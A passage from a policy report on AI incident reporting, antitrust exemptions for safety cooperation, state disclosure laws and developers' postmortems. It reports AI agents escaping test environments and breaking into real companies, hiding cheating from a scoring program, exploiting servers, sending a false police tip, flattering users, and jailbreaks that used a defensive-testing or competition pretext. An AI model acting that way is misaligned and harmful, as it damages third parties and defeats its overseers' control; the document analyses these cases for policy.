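A risk means the "potential" for one of these results, so near misses would count. The message board that let supposedly isolated agents cooperate would very likely qualify under the fourth item. A chatbot's bad medical advice would not qualify, and neither would Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, unless someone could connect it to a loss of control. The bill would therefore protect reports about the most dangerous incidents and leave most everyday failures under existing law.

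Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. A recipient would also have to use the information for security and maintain internal controls that limit other uses, or it would lose its own protection.

This works poorly for incidents that begin in training. Suppose a developer explains to a rival how it stopped its coding agents from hiding their cheating. The rival applies the lesson and also gets a more reliable product, which it advertises. The rival would then have to persuade a court that the commercial benefit was incidental. Letting recipients use a lesson broadly is the sensible way to avoid trade secret disputes, but under this bill a broad permission could be evidence of a second purpose.

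The companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill requires. The 2015 Act has no such clause. Because the exemption is a defence, a company might have to fight an expensive lawsuit to benefit from it. That is a reasonable safeguard against abuse, but it makes the bill less able to reassure nervous lawyers in advance, which is its main attraction.

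Before a coordinated delay, the companies would also have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The notice would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The companies would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period between the notice and the delay.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their actions were reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Under the bill, the exemption for exchanging information does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Release dates are not among these prohibited activities, so companies could presumably exchange them if the security purpose required it. The prohibitions don't apply to the exemption for delays.

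Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers that Senator Adam Schiff's office named in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Just Security's analysis also supports the bill, but its writers are from the Law Reform Institute, which drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors. They argue that legal uncertainty may deter start-ups even more than large companies, because start-ups can spend less on legal review, and that the bill would also protect smaller developers outside the Frontier Model Forum.

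### The attempt to use the defence bill

Schiff and Banks had already tried a faster route, submitting their exemption as an amendment to the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year, to which legislators often attach other measures. The Congressional Record (2026), under *Senate Resolution 801*, shows that they submitted the amendment on 13 July, ten days before they introduced the separate bill. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means it was available for later consideration and had not passed.

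The amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The July bill also expressly protects the agreement to delay, and it adds distillation by hostile states to the covered risks.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether there should be any exemption.

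### The dispute of autumn 2026

By then the argument had moved from security information to slowing AI down. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

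Amodei's and Altman's positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different kinds of cooperation. Amodei's is strongest if the talks concern timing. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and courts may condemn a contract that would solve this problem as per se illegal. For other kinds of cooperation, Altman's position is strongest, because existing law already lets companies publish failures, test each other's models and exchange technical warnings, and waiting for Congress gives them a reason to put this off.

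Subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit gave Amodei's side a useful example. The subscribers will have to show more than similar statements, because competitors often reach the same opinion independently. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to contain facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement. The suit may well fail on this ground, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to answer it.

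Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, the FTC chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. The exemptions would suspend competition that, in his view, was working. He had said in August that competition among model developers looked healthy, pointing to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

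The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", from the business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The charge has some logic. If the leading developers agree to slow down, they all keep their positions and save money on computing. If they also write the safety conditions, they can choose ones that a smaller company would struggle to meet. The carmakers' case shows that an industry can describe a delay as responsible cooperation when the delay also saves it money.

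The administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it evidently objects more to a joint slowdown than to shared warnings. Law360 describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but the Associated Press reports that Amodei sought only a narrow waiver for talks.

Most of the experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warns that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, while agencies can easily revise guidance. A third would rather have the government regulate frontier AI directly, so that companies would not need to agree among themselves.

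The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers are poor evidence about incident reports. An expert who rejects an exemption for joint delays could easily support one for technical warnings. The Schiff–Banks bill covers both, and a version limited to information sharing would be much easier to defend against the charge that it shields established companies from competition.

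### Whether antitrust is a convenient excuse

Felstead believes that exchanging incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that companies would probably win a challenge under the rule of reason. The case law supports this as long as the reports leave out prices, customers and future plans. Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from sharing.

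His second point is also plausible, because a small risk of a lawsuit can cancel the small gain from an exchange. In the earlier illustrative example, a company gained $1m by exchanging a redacted report with a rival that reciprocated. If defending a lawsuit would cost $20m, even when the company wins, a 5 per cent chance of being sued removes the whole gain. The lawyer who approves the exchange will probably be blamed if the company is sued, but get little credit if the exchange prevents an accident. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious in-house lawyers would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival developers.

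Companies can reduce the antitrust risk, though. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. But an incident exchange is permanent, so the companies could get one letter before the first emergency.

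Companies could also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. If they notify the government of a joint research venture, they can limit any damages to the actual loss, so the $300m in the earlier example would fall to $100m. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and the companies may recover legal fees if they win. The Act covers the exchange and analysis of research information but excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distribution, so it suits sharing incident reports better than agreements to delay.

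Felstead and Just Security both describe the Act's requirement of a formal contract as a drawback. The requirement is a minor burden for a permanent exchange, because members who want to keep their trade secrets need a written agreement anyway.

Antitrust law also doesn't stop a developer from publishing an incident report on its own or sending one to a regulator, so it cannot explain why a company keeps an incident from everybody. OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it later described to California, and fear of section 1 is not a good reason for withholding the others. When OpenAI redacted the investigators' report on Hugging Face, it cited intellectual property.

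Distillation is a better test of whether the legal fear is sincere. American developers all lose when a foreign company copies their models, so they have a commercial interest in sharing information about it, but by Meserole's account they still barely did so. That suggests the fear is real, though a company may also dislike telling rivals how much of its model someone has copied. With incident reports, companies have both commercial and legal reasons to stay silent, and an outsider cannot easily tell the two apart. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the Schiff–Banks bill, expects the bill to make this easier, because companies protected from legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

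## How laws that require incident reports protect company secrets

A developer that reports an incident to a government doesn't have to worry about antitrust law, and its competitors will probably never see the report. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require frontier developers to report certain incidents, and all four protect the reports' contents. The American laws require very little information, so officials may not learn enough from a report to help anyone avoid the same failure.

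### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and an amendment that rewrote it became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York Senate Bill S08828*, 2026). The act's reporting rules are in *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Illinois column below is based on the engrossed bill, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which later became *Public Act 104-0538*.

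| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident: specified serious harms, or a model that deceives its developer and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Same | Same | Serious incident: serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
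| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Required content | Date, why it qualifies, a short statement, whether internal use was involved | Same | Date, why it qualifies, a short statement | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; the Code adds a root cause analysis |
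| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state records law | Same | Same | Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code |
| Onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

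The three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (MS Law Group, 2026) predicts that most of the Illinois law's other duties will start by 2028.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers only the most capable general-purpose models, and Europe's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI called the internal model in the Hugging Face attack a research prototype, so Article 55 arguably did not apply to that model, though it did apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. The American laws expressly cover internal models. Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate duty to report to national authorities for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

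Short deadlines can force developers to report an incident before they understand its cause. OpenAI's security team discovered the Hugging Face attack on 19 July. If New York's rule had been in force, it would have required a report by about 22 July, and California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 3 August. Independent investigators corrected both companies' account of the agents' motives on 26 August, so a report that met either deadline would probably have given the wrong motive. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports when they assume the root cause analysis is finished. All three states allow a developer to amend its report later, but none requires it to, so a mistaken first account can remain on file. Under Europe's Code of Practice, developers are instead expected to provide regular updates and a final report within 60 days of resolving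 the incident.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

Of the three states' laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Arnold and Llerena think it arguably did not require a report. Three of the law's four triggers for a report require serious harm, which the attack did not cause. A fall in the value of a company's shares, however large, does not count as damage.

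The remaining trigger, for models that deceive their developer, applies only if the attack met all of several conditions. OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information, but Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had hidden anything. Investigators later found that the agents expected a scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating and looked for information about the program. This strengthens the case for deception, though a lawyer could still dispute whether an AI agent can intend to deceive.

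The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. It probably met this condition, because OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking of a particular program, not an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to satisfy. The incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from a single incident. The attack injured nobody and cost little, but the California Legislature listed cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models evading their developer's control, among the ways such a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI's agents did both, so the state could have reasonably argued that the law required a report.

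Because the threshold is so uncertain, a developer that wants to keep an incident private can usually find a legal reason to do so. Arnold and Llerena also object that the threshold is circular, because judging whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe requires the detailed information that the report was supposed to supply.

The original RAISE bill, as published by the New York State Senate, had a broader rule. It covered a model autonomously doing things no user had requested, even without deception, if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have fit that wording better than California's definition, which New York adopted instead.

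Broader triggers would revive the Frontier Model Forum's worry about noise. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would have developers send a brief notice about any unexpected event that showed advanced cyber or biological abilities or a failure of safeguards, and a detailed report only about the worst events. Current state laws require only a brief notice, so California could widen its trigger considerably without adding much work.

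### How little the reports must contain

A developer could describe the Hugging Face attack to California in one sentence: "Two of our models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems." Together with the other brief items California requires, this would arguably satisfy the law. The state would not learn how the models got out, which monitors were off, or what in their training had encouraged this behavior.

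Arnold and Llerena list other questions that such a report would leave open, including whether earlier incidents should have warned the developer, how quickly it told the victims, and what safeguards it would add before restarting its tests. They want agencies to have the power to investigate and to write more detailed rules. New York has taken a step in this direction with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), under which the office that receives the reports may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. That office is part of the state's financial regulator and could in time ask for much more than California does.

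The state laws let developers redact trade secrets, but only from documents they have to publish, such as their safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. They can also redact details to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts anything has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

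These redaction rules don't cover incident reports sent to an agency. In practice a developer hardly needs them there, because it can leave a training method out of a "short and plain statement" without saying so, whereas readers of a redacted document can see that something is missing.

Illinois also plans to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The engrossed bill gives the auditor access to unredacted material, under whatever security rules the developer reasonably needs, but gives the state agency and the attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report. A private auditor could therefore know more about a developer's failures than the state does.

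### What a competitor's records request would obtain

American records laws let anyone, including a company looking for a rival's secrets, ask a government body for its documents. California, New York and Illinois each exempt incident reports entirely from their records laws, so a developer doesn't have to mark anything as confidential or show that releasing it would cause harm.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access. They wrote that these reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not give trade secrets as the reason for the exemption. Their concern is a good reason to withhold a report while a weakness remains open, but a weaker one three years later, and the exemption has no end date.

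A state public-records exemption does not bind the federal government. If California sends a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act applies to that copy, and the developer has to rely on the act's exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company.

The Supreme Court made exemption 4 much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Lower courts had long required proof that releasing such information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under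 an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

Under this test, a developer that never publishes its incident reports could probably keep one from a competitor without explaining how the competitor would benefit from it. A developer that had already published most of the facts in a report would struggle to protect those facts, but could still protect the rest. The ruling therefore slightly favours companies that are consistently secretive. Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal officials who disclose companies' secrets without authorisation.

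EU law also protects reports but leaves more room for disclosure. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets, source code and other business information confidential, to request only data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. It explicitly allows authorities to issue warnings. The EU's general law on access to documents also protects commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist could argue that a dangerous failure meets that condition, whereas exemption 4 has no public-interest test.

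None of the three state exemptions stops prosecutors from using a report. In Illinois, the attorney general receives it at the same time as the emergency management agency. New York's office must consider passing it to the attorney general. California's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed more than 80 losses of control that the company had described to state investigators, so information that a competitor can't get through a records request can still become public in a complaint. AI developers get confidentiality but not the protection against penalties that pilots also have when they report their errors to NASA.

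### Crash reports with the story removed

The state AI laws are too new to show how companies behave under them, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has collected reports on automated driving since 2021. Its standing order, issued that June, requires carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving driverless systems or advanced driver assistance. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. Cruise received a $1.5m penalty for violating this order by submitting incomplete crash reports.

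NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet that lists the company's name, the vehicle, the city, the speed, what the vehicle hit and how badly people were hurt. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three things as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a written account of the crash.

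In the data that NHTSA published through 2025, Tesla routinely had the crash narratives withheld, while Waymo let the public read them. Without the narratives, a crash in which another driver reversed into the car can look almost identical to an outside analyst to one in which the car misjudged a gap while merging. The spreadsheet might record both as a collision between a car moving at 8 miles an hour and another vehicle, with no injuries.

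Tesla defended this secrecy when *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for withheld crash information, arguing in 2025 that competitors could use the information to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. The argument is reasonable for the version numbers, because a rival could match them with crashes and see which changes had helped. It is less convincing for the narratives, most of which describe the vehicles' movements without explaining the software's decisions. Waymo published its narratives and kept expanding, so they evidently did not give away anything essential to its business.

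Waymo also has a commercial reason to be open. Many of its narratives describe other drivers hitting a stationary or slow-moving Waymo car, which makes the company look good. A company whose narratives mostly described its own errors would have more to lose by publishing them.

Even complete narratives would not show which company is safest, since the order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. In the first year of data on driver assistance, Tesla reported 273 of the 392 crashes. It had far more of these cars on the road than most of its competitors, and its cars automatically sent it data, so it learned of crashes that another manufacturer might have missed. NHTSA warned against comparing manufacturers for these reasons. Waymo publishes its mileage separately, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate.

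NHTSA can read incident reports in full and act on details withheld from the public. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. The public learned of a possible pattern even though the narratives remained confidential. This worked because the agency had detailed reports, engineers to compare them, and the power to order a recall. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over AI models, and the reports it receives can be as short as one sentence.

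An AI regulator could decide confidentiality field by field, as NHTSA does. It could publish the date, the type of incident, whether an internal model was involved, which kind of safeguard failed and how long the developer took to notice. The developer could ask it to withhold the training details. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, though, readers would often guess which one was responsible, so this approach would do less to protect a developer's reputation than its secrets.

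### Full reports that nobody else reads

Confidentiality can make honest reporting much cheaper for a company. In the earlier example, a public failure cost a developer $50m. SB 53 adds a civil penalty of up to $1m for a large developer that fails to report. If reporting meant publishing, a developer that cared only about money would stay silent unless the chance of being discovered exceeded

50 / (50 + 1) = 98 per cent.

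Now suppose the report is confidential and has a 5 per cent chance of leaking. Reporting costs 0.05 × $50m, or $2.5m, on average, so the developer should report whenever the chance of discovery exceeds

2.5 / (50 + 1) = 4.9 per cent.

The penalty is the same in both cases, so confidentiality accounts for nearly all of the difference. The calculation leaves out the chance that the agency itself will sue, which would raise the cost of reporting. It also assumes that a confidential report is worth reading. The state laws don't require developers to report root causes or provide logs, even though the strong secrecy they give developers would justify requiring both.

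Other developers may also learn nothing from a report, because none of the state laws provides for sending it to them. California's office must instead produce an anonymised, aggregated summary for the legislature and governor every year, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

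A lesson from an incident reported in January 2027 could take almost a year to appear in California's next summary, and perhaps two years in Illinois. By then competitors will have trained several new models, and the report will have lost much of its commercial value and much of its value as a warning. Aggregation makes it less useful still, because a line such as "Three incidents involved internal models" protects every developer's secrets but gives engineers nothing to check.

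Summaries of the risks from internal use are even harder to pass on. Large developers normally send these summaries to the states every three months, and the summaries may contain the best official information about unreleased models. New York can share them with other government bodies, but California's law and the engrossed Illinois bill, which authorise their agencies to forward incident reports, contain no such provision for these summaries. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government is usually better placed to handle national security risks, and that information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" is much less useful. They also propose letting governments warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

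### The objection to compulsory sharing

According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), a federal draft would require large developers to report accidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to submit to audits by licensed private organisations. NetChoice, a technology industry group, opposed the draft in June 2026. One of its objections, raised by Patrick Hedger, was that the audits and data sharing could put companies' trade secrets and private records at risk.

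The objection that mandatory reporting puts company secrets at risk has merit. An agency that collects detailed reports from every frontier developer holds information that no single company has, and a thief could steal it all in one break-in. Officials and auditors who read the reports can later take jobs at competitors. A statute can punish a leak but can't make the information secret again. A developer can also leave a private exchange it no longer trusts, but it can't opt out of mandatory reporting.

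Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replied that going without the independent auditors would be riskier than using them. The danger also depends on what the government collects. Audits with access to training records could expose valuable secrets, so Illinois's limits on copying and removing material are sensible. The notices SB 53 requires contain almost nothing a competitor could use. An agency can also inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's premises instead of storing a copy.

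### Proposals for voluntary federal reporting

In July, the draft's six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI. Two days earlier, on 21 July, Senator Mark Warner had introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which takes a more cautious approach to incident reports. According to Lau and colleagues, it would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents and a framework for testing frontier models before release. They also note that the House's version of the annual defence bill includes an incident reporting programme for the Pentagon's own AI.

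In *Message Incoming* (2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues described how a voluntary system might protect secrets. They proposed putting it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not punish companies, much as NASA runs the reporting system for pilots. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the system's staff, and only government agencies would see sensitive specifications. They estimated that the system would cost $10m to $25m a year.

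One useful proposal addresses free riding. A company that let the reporting system share a redacted, anonymous version of its report with other contributors would get earlier or fuller access to their reports. A company that refused could still report but would lose this advantage. California's law offers no such reward, since a developer that reports an incident receives the same annual summary as everyone else.

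A voluntary system largely avoids NetChoice's objection, because a developer can withhold whatever it considers too valuable. For the same reason, it is likely to miss the incidents that reveal most about training or unreleased models. A developer could also report a few harmless failures to qualify for access and then read its competitors' reports of more serious ones, unless the staff could check what it had left out.

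## What AI developers choose to publish about their own failures

Developers already publish postmortems of some failures that no law requires them to report. A postmortem describes a failure, its causes and how the developer fixed it. These documents show what a company will reveal voluntarily, and many contain far more than the short statement California requires.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive ideas. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), from Anthropic, explains why Claude gave some users worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers things Claude should not have done on real websites, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

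| | OpenAI, May 2025 | McAllister for Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause given | Training changes that together weakened the main reward signal | Three infrastructure bugs | Claude's "persistence" when something blocks its task |
| Detail disclosed | A new reward based on user ratings; the steps of pre-launch review | Types of chip, the compiler fault, the share of requests affected | Which models acted, and how they got around restrictions |
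| Left out | What the main signal measures, the weight of each signal, test scores | Total numbers of requests and users | The organisations' names, and details that could expose their weaknesses |
| Delay | 7 days after the update reached everyone | 43 days after the first bug | 83 days after the police tip |
| Repair | Withdrew the update; added tests for flattery | Fixed the bugs; more sensitive tests, run on live systems | Cut internal tests off from the live internet; built a tool to block such actions |

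### Why ChatGPT flattered its users

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. The April 2025 update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to user ratings and the main signal, which other developers would very much like to know. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 8 − 3w overall and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w is above one third. OpenAI did publish a warning that user ratings can favor flattery, and anyone who trains on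 them can test for it before a launch.

OpenAI was franker about its own judgement. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call", an admission that a company concerned only about lawsuits would have left out.

OpenAI had published a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days earlier, promising better training techniques and more guardrails. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, recalled criticising that post as "relatively thin" and was delighted with the longer second post.

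### Three bugs at Anthropic

The September 2025 postmortem is about quality more than safety, but it has the most engineering detail of the three. Anthropic disclosed how it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. From 5 August, one bug sent some requests to servers set up for a version of Claude that could read longer documents. In the worst hour, this affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration also put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The last bug, in the compiler that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips, sometimes excluded the most likely next word from Claude's choices.

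Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually publish this much detail about its infrastructure. It had a commercial reason to make an exception, because some customers suspected it of quietly serving a weaker Claude when demand was high, and a denial without details would have persuaded few of them. Willison, who quotes the denial, welcomed the detail and thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had been notably damaged.

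Competitors learned a good deal about how Anthropic serves its models but almost nothing about how it trains them. Other companies that use Google's chips could also check their own systems for the compiler fault.

Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic understood it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that they began complaining in August and early September, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* says the company admitted it had missed the faults for too long. Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September. According to FAUN.dev, only one repair remained by then, on Amazon's cloud service, and Anthropic completed it the next day.

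### Claude on real websites

Nobody outside Anthropic had complained about most of the actions in the October 2026 report. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it found and exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the fee.

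Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and published on 9 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another 11 to tell the public, so the police were mostly complaining about poor monitoring. The test instructions banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

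Anthropic withheld the organisations' names because they had asked it to and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. These reasons have little to do with Anthropic's own trade secrets. However, its explanation of the failure is less useful to other developers than OpenAI's, because "persistence" describes what Claude did. OpenAI pointed to an extra reward based on user ratings, which engineers elsewhere can look for in their own training.

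### A disclosure that prompted another

The best evidence that voluntary publication helps competitors comes from July 2026. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic started searching its own test records for similar incidents, and within a day it had found three.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. Anthropic had checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude used an internet connection that was not supposed to exist and broke into real organisations' systems. In one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The organisations had not detected the break-ins, so Anthropic disclosed incidents it might have kept quiet.

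The account was also flattering to Anthropic in places. Anthropic listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that it had found its own and that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. An airline following its industry's norm would not have published that list. Anthropic also judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which put most of the blame on the test set-up.

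Anthropic revised both the count and the diagnosis six weeks after its July post. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also identified two recurring faults in Claude itself. Claude tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it showed "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Someone who read only the July post would have concluded that better network settings would mostly fix the problem.

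### Reports about attackers

Developers write much more freely about other people's misconduct than about their own failures. Their threat intelligence reports describe how others misused their models and how the developers responded. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published one within the same six weeks in autumn 2025, which makes the reports easy to compare.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company and split the work into steps that looked innocent. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a handful of points. Anthropic disclosed much less about its own defences. It conceded that the attackers had gone unnoticed long enough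 to launch their campaign, but did not say how long. Security researchers complained that it had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could use to check whether they were victims.

The report also advertised Claude. It told readers that Claude could run most of an espionage campaign, that Anthropic had caught the people responsible, and that Anthropic's investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. But Anthropic also admitted that Claude sometimes invented passwords it claimed to have found.

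OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), Google admitted that an attacker had got past Gemini's refusals by pretending to be in a hacking competition. Google also said that it had strengthened its defences, and it promoted its own AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws.

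Protecting commercial secrets can give a developer a reason to disclose wrongdoing by others. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Publishing those figures embarrassed its rivals and implied that Claude was worth copying. Such reports are useful to defenders, but they are poor evidence that a developer will be as open about its own failures.

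### Which failures companies publish

Selective disclosure means publishing some facts about failures and withholding others. Companies have the most reason to publish failures that users have already seen, because silence would only add suspicion. Both 2025 postmortems covered failures of this kind. Companies also prefer to wait until they have a fix to announce, which protects users from attackers and lets the company report the problem as solved.

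A failure that makes the company look good in retrospect is even easier to publish. Anthropic's July 2026 account partly fits this description, since it described a careful search and a new model that behaved better than its predecessors. But the incidents were serious, and Anthropic could not have expected much praise for them.

In a similar incident in May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed login details during a security test and got into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether Google was withholding an incident or had none to report.

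### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller who knows how good its product is and can prove it, but cannot lie. They argued that if such a seller stays silent, buyers should infer that the product is poor.

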